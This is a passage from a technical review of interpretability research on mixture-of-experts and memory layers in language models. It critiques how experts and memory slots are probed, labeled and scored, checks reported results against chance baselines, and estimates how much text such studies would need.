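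| Qwen3-4B (dense) | None | 36 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0625 | 6,144 | 78 |

The paper describes a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the best expert, so the choice probably depends on the test scores. Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of about 80%. By luck alone, the best of Qwen3-4B's 36 probes would score about 82% on its test tokens. The best of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 probes would score about 95%, because there are more probes to choose from and each is tested on far fewer tokens. This example exaggerates the bias, since real probes differ in quality and their test tokens overlap. But the bias grows as routing becomes sparser, so it could produce at least part of the reported trend.

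A probe inside an expert also has an easier task. If 2,500 tokens are in superscripts and an expert receives 300 of them, a neuron that is active on all 300 has perfect recall in the probe, even though its sensitivity over all the text is only 12%. A dense neuron would have to be active on all 2,500 for perfect recall.

The paper's appendices describe no controls for these effects. Several would be straightforward:

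- Shuffling the labels before choosing the best expert would show how high the scores can get by chance.
- Running the same probes on an untrained model would show how much of the score depends on training.
- Dividing each dense layer into blocks of neurons, and giving each block only some of the tokens, would give dense models the same number of tries.

The conclusion may still be right. In the Sparse Transformer, where the comparison used randomly chosen neurons and a balanced test, sparsity had a large effect, though that model selects individual neurons rather than whole experts. The comparison between OLMoE and OLMo-7B makes total size an unlikely explanation, but OLMoE has about three times as many feed-forward neurons, so width could account for some of its advantage.

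### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also wrote and tested labels for about 1,100 whole experts from OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They ran two million tokens of text through each model in 32-token passages, and kept the 40 passages in which each expert's peak activation was highest. The explainer, Gemini 3 Flash, read 20 of these passages and the tokens that the expert's output promoted most, then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. As scorer, the same model read ten of the remaining passages and ten from other experts in the same layer, and judged whether the marked tokens in each fitted the label.

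Most experts had an F1 score above 0.8, and many in Qwen3 exceeded 0.9. On this test, a scorer that always answered "yes" would get 0.67. Qwen3 has the sparsest routing of the three models, but three are too few to establish a trend.

The bigger limitation is that 40 passages are a tiny part of what an expert processes. An average OLMoE expert would be active somewhere in nearly all of the 62,500 passages, so the labels and tests cover about the top 0.06%. For example, one expert in layer 14 has a label about the mechanics, statistics and character classes of role-playing games, with an F1 of 0.82. Role-playing games make up far less than 12.5% of ordinary text, so the label must leave out most of what this expert processes, unless the router uses it very rarely. The router sends it mainly common words such as "and", "of" and "into". The label may still describe well what the expert does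 when its contribution is large.

Some labels are also too vague to tell experts apart. About a third of the 64 labels for layer 4 of ERNIE begin with some version of "mid-word" or "sub-word", and one reads "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms." Scoring experts with each other's labels would show how much this matters.

Most of the failures that the paper examines have the opposite fault, a label that is too narrow. Eleven of one expert's top 20 passages included "i.e.", so its label was about abbreviations. But the expert was also active on the start of "Answers", the drive letter in file paths and the first letter of "npr.org". The scorer accepted only three of the ten active passages, and no inactive ones.

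Herbst, Wermter and Lee say that describing a dense layer as a whole is nearly impossible because its neurons are active on almost all tokens. They don't test this by labeling dense layers with the same method. The fairest comparison would be to divide a dense layer into 64 blocks of neurons and rank passages by the length of each block's output. Each block's top passages might well have something in common too, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for most random directions in BERT.

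### The trigger-and-target test

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels describe what experts do to the output. They had Gemini write 20 test sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, based on the expert's label. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

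The test multiplies the expert's contribution $v$ at the trigger by the model's output weights for the target token $t$:

$$A_{v\to t}=\mathrm{LN}_{\text{linear}}(v)^\top W_U[:,t].$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix of output weights and $\mathrm{LN}_{\text{linear}}$ is a linear approximation of the final rescaling step. The method then ranks the layer's 64 experts by this number. In most cases, the labeled expert came first or was among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

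Both figures need to be compared with chance. The router selects only eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert is in the top eight unless its contribution is negative. Ranking first is more informative, since an expert chosen at random from the selected eight would do so only one time in eight. If the router used experts evenly, it would leave out any particular expert 87.5% of the time, so leaving this one out on 80% of the control sentences is unremarkable. The router consistently selected the expert on its own sentences, which is more useful evidence because chance would give only 12.5%.

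The test doesn't intervene on anything, although the paper calls it causal attribution. Like VocabProj, it doesn't account for what later layers do with the output. Establishing a causal effect would require removing the expert's contribution at the trigger and checking whether the target became less likely.

### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue instead that a typical expert handles a collection of unrelated features. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Lasy and colleagues expect an expert's features to be unrelated because features that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, as in superposition.

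They also point out that training usually penalizes uneven use of experts, so if a batch covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts. This argument seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens probably cover many topics.

To find out what drives selection, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the running vector into features. An expert is selected if its router score $h_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_i$ set by the competing experts, so its margin is $m_i=h_i-\tau_i$. For a feature with activation $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, they estimate its contribution to the margin as

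$$c_{if}=z_f\,d_f^\top\nabla_x m_i(x).$$

One study assigns each feature to at most one expert, favoring features that contribute more when the router selects that expert than when it doesn't. It then sorts written explanations of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, its top 20 features would all be in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. Experts' top 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 groups for a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 for one in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One expert's features included both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

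These results are strong evidence against each expert having one topic, but weaker evidence against each having a narrow task. An expert that closes brackets might depend on separate features for equations, program code and citations. The explanations of these features would belong to different groups, even though the expert did the same thing in each case. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by content or by the processing the inputs need.

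### The same labels on a harder test

Lasy and colleagues also had a language model write explanations from each expert's top 45 features. They showed it passages where a feature was active and the router selected the expert, and others where the feature was active but the router didn't select the expert. They compared these explanations with labels produced by Herbst and colleagues' method. For each expert, a scorer judged 15 passages in which the router selected it and 85 in which it didn't. The table gives the average F1 scores.

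| Source of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Features that drive selection (RouterInterp) | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Passages with the highest router weights | 0.417 | Not reported |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Lookup table of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp's lead over the lookup table on gpt-oss-20b is about 65%, although the conference abstract of *RouterInterp* gave 57%.

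The drop from above 0.8 to between 0.3 and 0.4 doesn't mean most of the original labels were wrong. If a scorer accepts 80% of active passages and 20% of inactive ones, its F1 is 0.80 on a test with 10 of each, but 0.55 on a test with 15 active and 85 inactive passages. The new scorer was also stricter, and the test no longer used only the strongest activations. The labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

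The new test also favors RouterInterp because it is based on when the router selects an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues' labels describe when an expert makes a large contribution. This may be why passages with high router weights produced better explanations than passages with large contributions, so the result is not evidence that router weight is the better measure of activity.

Passages in which an expert is inactive may also be unusual, as they may be for any unit that is often active. If an expert handles 12.5% of tokens and those tokens are spread evenly, only about 1.4% of 32-token passages contain none of them.

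Even RouterInterp's explanations predict selection only moderately well. They are also long, because they list every distinct pattern among the 45 features. An expert that needs such an explanation therefore passes only the list rule.

### Neurons across expert boundaries

Zhou and colleagues looked for specialization among neurons rather than experts. They measured neuron importance in six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each type of text. The selected sets overlapped by 58% to 74% for two separate samples of the same type and by 15% to 24% for samples of different types, compared with about 6% expected for random sets.

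Some of this agreement comes from the router, because a neuron's importance includes its expert's router weight. But the selected neurons also overlapped within experts. Randomly drawing the same number of neurons from each expert lowered the overlap by 22 to 40 percentage points on average.

Most experts contained important neurons for several types of text, but not in equal numbers. For a given type, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons selected only for that type. The router also sent these experts more of that type of text. This could explain why some researchers find experts that specialize in certain domains, while others see no clear boundaries between them.

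Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert could represent each of its features cleanly, as in Chaudhari and colleagues' toy models, even if the features are unrelated. The expert would then contain monosemantic neurons without being monosemantic itself. This would also reconcile much of the evidence above. However, Zhou and colleagues don't show that the neurons are monosemantic. A neuron important only for mathematics could still respond to several unrelated things in mathematical text.

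### What would settle the disagreement

A useful experiment would test Herbst and colleagues' labels on passages from the whole range of an expert's contributions, not just the strongest. If the role-playing expert's label fits the strongest few percent of passages but not those with moderate activation, the expert does other things that the label leaves out.

Another test would compare an expert's effects across the different groups of inputs that Lasy and colleagues found. A bracket-closing expert should promote closing brackets in equations, code and citations, and removing its contribution should make them less likely in all three. An expert that combines unrelated features should have different effects on different groups. Zhou and colleagues' measure could also show whether the groups depend on the same neurons. Separate sets of neurons with separate effects would suggest that the expert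 is several smaller units that share a router weight.

Any comparison of labels should also use the same passages, scorer and maximum length. Otherwise, a description of up to 45 features may score higher than a 12-word label simply because it can list more.

### Models designed to be interpretable

Some researchers have designed mixtures of experts specifically to make their parts easier to understand. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, call their design MoE-X. It uses ReLU in every expert so that many neurons are exactly zero, and its router prefers experts that it expects to have few active neurons. For an expert with $D$ neurons, the expected number is approximately

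$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs before ReLU, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The router can estimate this from summary statistics of the weights, without running every expert.

To choose the design, Yang and colleagues trained small models on written records of chess games. Chess provides known concepts to test, because the moves determine the position on the board. For each property $p$ of the board, they found the neuron that detected it best, then averaged over the set of properties $P$:

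$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\max_i \text{F1}(i,p).$$

Wider layers scored higher, and limiting the number of active neurons usually raised scores too, although the strictest limits weren't always best. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder trained on a model with 2,048 neurons per layer. The two setups had about the same total number of parameters.

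This score doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, but it shares a weakness with Herbst and colleagues' probes: it takes the best neuron for each property, so a wider layer has more chances of a high score. Like other probing results, it also leaves most of the layer's neurons unexamined. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X also predicts ordinary text better than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than sparse autoencoders.

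*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) instead increased the number of experts to 262,144 per layer. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet builds them from parts. In one version, a layer has 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and each of the $512\times512$ combinations counts as an expert. A version with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 0.478 on eight standard tests, slightly below the 0.484 of a dense model of similar size trained on the same amount of text.

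The published examples show the tokens on which an expert had its highest routing scores. Herbst and colleagues' objection applies to these scores because they measure selection, not how much the expert contributed. The examples also leave room for doubt about the labels. One expert, labeled "Chemical Compounds", has its highest score on the "O" in "HClO" and its next highest on the "F" in "Formula F2", in a passage about red algae. The expert may respond to short codes made of letters and numbers, whether or not they refer to chemicals.

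A layer also has far fewer separate units to explain than it has experts. In the version that builds each expert from a first half and a second half, every expert shares each of its halves with 511 others, so the layer's 262,144 experts are combinations of only 1,024 different halves. If explanations of the halves predicted activity as well as explanations of the combinations did, the experts would not be the natural units to score.

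## Scoring memory slots

Each memory slot has a fixed value vector, as a neuron does, and is inactive on nearly every token. This may make slots easier to score, since a short explanation might cover everything a slot does, but it also makes them harder to score, since it takes a lot of text to find enough examples of one in use.

### Finding a slot by halves

*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* builds each key from two halves, called sub-keys, because comparing every token with a million full keys would be far too slow. A table of $N$ slots then needs only two lists of $\sqrt N$ sub-keys, since each pairing of one sub-key from each list gives a different key. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes the table as a square grid, in which one sub-key determines a slot's row and the other its column.

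The model also splits the token's query $q$ into two halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$. The match with the slot in row $i$ and column $j$ is the sum of two smaller matches:

$$s_{ij}=q_1\cdot c_i+q_2\cdot c'_j.$$

Suppose a grid has four rows and four columns, and the model reads two slots per token. The first half of the query scores 3, 1, 2.5 and 0 against the rows, and the second half scores 2, 0.5, 1 and −1 against the columns. The model keeps the two best rows and the two best columns, then adds their scores.

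| | Column 1 (score 2) | Column 3 (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (score 3) | 5 | 4 |
| Row 3 (score 2.5) | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The two best slots are both in column 1, with scores of 5 and 4.5. A softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the two value vectors.

This shortcut always finds the highest-scoring slots. Any slot in row 2, for example, scores lower than the slots in rows 1 and 3 of the same column, so it can't be among the best two. For a table of about a million slots, the model compares the query with 2,048 sub-keys instead of a million full keys.

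A slot's activation is its weight, or zero if the model doesn't select it. The main experiments in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* run four lookups per token, called heads, so each slot has four weights. Each head has its own queries and sub-keys, but the heads share the value vectors, so every slot has four keys and could respond to a different pattern through each. Summing the four weights gives one activation per token, but scoring the heads separately would show whether a slot looks polysemantic only because it has four keys.

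### How rarely the model reads a slot

Each of those four heads reads 32 of 262,144 slots, so the average slot is active on about one token in 2,000. If each token read 64 slots from the 64 million in Berges and colleagues' largest table, the average slot would be active on one token in a million.

Many slots are read far less often than average. The model in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* had about a million slots and was tested on 5,000 news articles. The training articles average 700 words, so the test set probably has around 3.5 million words. If the model had used all slots equally, it would have read each one more than 400 times, but it read only 80.3% of them. Without batch normalization, which rescales the query, it read only about a quarter.

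### Evidence about single slots

*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) describes a memory layer that rewrites its slots while the model reads. Each token's query selects eight slots, and the layer updates them with information about the next token. Researchers can therefore trace a slot's contents back to the text they came from.

Zhao and Jones use an example text of about 4,000 tokens that contains five ID codes, each with a six-digit number. After reading the text four times, the model had to give the number for one ID, 964876. Zhao and Jones list the eight slots that each of two layers read for each digit. In about two-thirds of these 96 reads, the slot contained the correct next digit from the correct entry. Other slots contained digits from the wrong entries or unrelated words such as "frowned".

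Zhao and Jones give no baseline for this, but chance is an unlikely explanation. A slot written by a random token would contain the right digit from the right entry only about once in 4,000 reads. But this is a single example, and it doesn't show whether the answer depended on what the slots contained. One could test that by zeroing the slots with the correct digit and comparing the result with zeroing the same number of other slots.

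The slots also have no lasting meaning to explain, since the next text can overwrite them. But in an ordinary memory layer, the values stay fixed after training. Each training token changes only the slots it reads, so researchers could in principle record which texts shaped each slot, but only during training.

*MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) uses a different kind of lookup. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row of slots, and a router chooses among them based on the context. In one example, the router mainly chooses one slot for "bank" in two passages about finance and another for "bank" in a passage about a river.

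Such examples are easy to find by chance. One of their models has 144 places where a router chooses from 12 slots. If each router picked its top slot at random, the two finance passages would share a top slot and the river passage would have a different one at about 11 of the 144 places.

### Evidence about routers and layers

Li and colleagues also tested word senses more systematically, using a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, labeled by whether the word has the same sense in both. They kept 670 pairs, 354 with the same sense and 316 with different senses. Because the router can use only the text before the word, they required the word to be in the second half of each sentence. Even so, in half of the pairs at least one sentence had five or fewer tokens before the word.

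At each of the 144 places, which are 12 heads in each of 12 memory layers, the router selects two of the 12 slots. If two occurrences of a word share $o$ slots, the overlap corrected for chance is

$$\tilde O=\frac{o-\tfrac13}{2-\tfrac13},$$

because two random selections share a third of a slot on average. The result is 1 for two shared slots, 0.4 for one and −0.2 for none.

Average overlap was higher for same-sense pairs at 110 of the 144 places. A second measure, which compares the routers' full set of weights, showed greater similarity for same-sense pairs at 117. If sense made no difference, each count should be about 72. But the 144 results come from the same sentences, so they are not independent, and shuffling the sense labels would give a better baseline.

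The effect is also small. At the place with the largest difference in overlap, same-sense pairs scored 0.094 higher (95% interval 0.036 to 0.152), or about 0.16 more shared slots out of two. A separate gate there is nearly closed, so the memory adds very little to the model. When Li and colleagues gave less weight to pairs with nearly closed gates, the second measure had an interval entirely above zero at 15 places, compared with about four expected by chance.

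This test resembles probing, but it evaluates the router rather than individual slots. A router could separate the two senses of "bank" even if each slot it chose also served several unrelated senses. An untrained router might also partly separate the two senses.

*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory" as Geva and colleagues did, to mean an ordinary feed-forward layer, so its "memory cells" are neurons rather than slots in a sparse table. Unusually, each of these layers receives only the current token's embedding, without any context, so a neuron's activation on a given token is always the same.

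They grouped all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary by their neuron activations. In the first layer, they found clusters of personal names, places and punctuation marks. They also report a high "clustering coefficient" in all 24 layers, but they show it only in a chart and don't define it or compare it with a baseline.

The clusters consist of tokens, not neurons, and tokens can form perfect clusters even if every neuron is polysemantic. Suppose a layer has three neurons:

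| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Places | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Punctuation | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three groups are completely separate, but each neuron responds to two of them. The token embeddings may already form similar clusters, and clustering them directly would show how much the layer adds.

Jaiswal and colleagues did intervene on the model, but they halved the output of all the feed-forward layers at once. This reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 36% to 11%. Accuracy on Winogrande, which they class as a reasoning task, fell only from 52% to 50%. They conclude that these layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. But Winogrande offers two options, so the model started barely above chance and had little accuracy to lose.

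| Evidence | Kind of test | What it describes | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jones, digits | Tracing stored content | Single slots, in one example | None |
| Li and colleagues, "bank" | Reading chosen examples | One token's slots at one router | A passage with another sense |
| Li and colleagues, 670 pairs | Comparison by known word sense | Each router | Random slot choice, for overlap only |
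| Jaiswal and colleagues, clusters | Clustering of tokens | A whole layer | None |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, halved output | Intervention | All feed-forward layers | The same model at full strength |

None of these tests involves explaining a slot and then scoring the explanation. No published study appears to have applied simulation, detection or intervention scores to individual memory slots, although one could be easy to miss because work on memory layers goes by many names.

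### How much text a study would need

A slot that the model reads on average once per million tokens will average 20 activations in 20 million tokens. But if the reads are independent, 47% of such slots will have fewer than 20 activations in that much text. A 95% chance of at least 20 requires about 28 million tokens.

| Lookup | Average firing rate | Tokens for a 95% chance of 20 activations |
|---|---|---|
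| 128 of 262,144 slots (*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*) | 1 in 2,048 | 57,000 |
| 8 of 262,144 slots (Zhao and Jones) | 1 in 32,768 | 910,000 |
| 64 of 67 million slots (hypothetical) | 1 in 1,048,576 | 29 million |

Reads are often not independent. A slot for a chess opening might be active five times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens. If reads always came in groups of five, finding 20 different articles would take about 100 million tokens on average, and 140 million for a 95% chance of finding them all. One pass through the text can collect examples for every slot in the sample, but researchers should choose the slots at random beforehand, because choosing from those that turn out to be active would favor frequently read slots.

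Twenty activations are enough for a rough score. If the explainer is given ten of them and its explanation fits nine of the other ten, the slot's specificity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to nearly 100%. That interval is too wide for ranking individual slots, but an average over 200 slots would be much more reliable.

### Near misses from the lookup itself

The lookup already produces many near misses. A head that reads 32 slots first combines its 32 best rows with its 32 best columns to get 1,024 candidates, then rejects 992 of them. Across the table, the model therefore rejects candidate slots 31 times as often as it reads them. A typical slot with 28 reads would have about 870 near misses in the same text, and researchers would only need to save them.

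Suppose an explanation fits 25 of the 28 reads and 87 of the near misses. Its specificity is 89%, but its sensitivity on these tokens is only $25/112$, or 22%. Near misses don't cover every possible error, so the study would also have to search ordinary text for the stated concept. If the explanation matched just one in 100,000 of the other 28 million tokens, that would add 280 matches and lower the sensitivity to 6%.

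Some near misses occur because the layer selected another slot with almost the same value vector. The unselected slot then has low sensitivity, even though the layer as a whole handles the concept consistently. Comparing the two slots' value vectors would identify these cases.

Slots in the same row share a sub-key, much as Monet's experts share halves, so a study should also try to explain the rows and columns. A table of a million slots has only about 2,000 rows and columns combined per head.

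### Unread slots and slots for one word

A slot that the model never reads in 28 million tokens probably has a firing rate below one in nine million, but it may not be dead. Li and colleagues checked 1,728 combinations of router and slot number on about a million tokens from each of several sources. The routers never selected four of them on web text similar to the training data, and never selected 42 of them on Shakespeare. A study should therefore try several kinds of text and report the share of unread slots separately, instead of scoring those slots zero or leaving them out.

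VocabProj can describe an unread slot from its value vector, but only if training changed that vector. A slot that the model never read during training would still have roughly its random starting values, so any description based on them would be meaningless.

Researchers should also report separately any slot tied to a single word, such as "Wednesday", because the lookup table of tokens already predicts it perfectly. For the neurons in *MemoryLLM*, which depend only on the current token, they could skip sampling, list each neuron's activation on the whole vocabulary, and use word frequencies to calculate its exact specificity and sensitivity for any explanation about single tokens.

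In the standard version of *MoME*, every slot belongs to one token, so "the word bank" would be a correct but useless explanation for any slot in the row for "bank". A fair test of the explanation "the side of a river" would take its inactive examples from other uses of "bank". Each head reads two of the row's 12 slots, so the average slot is active on a sixth of the word's occurrences, and collecting 20 activations takes about 120 occurrences. For a word that appears once in a million tokens, that means about 120 million tokens.
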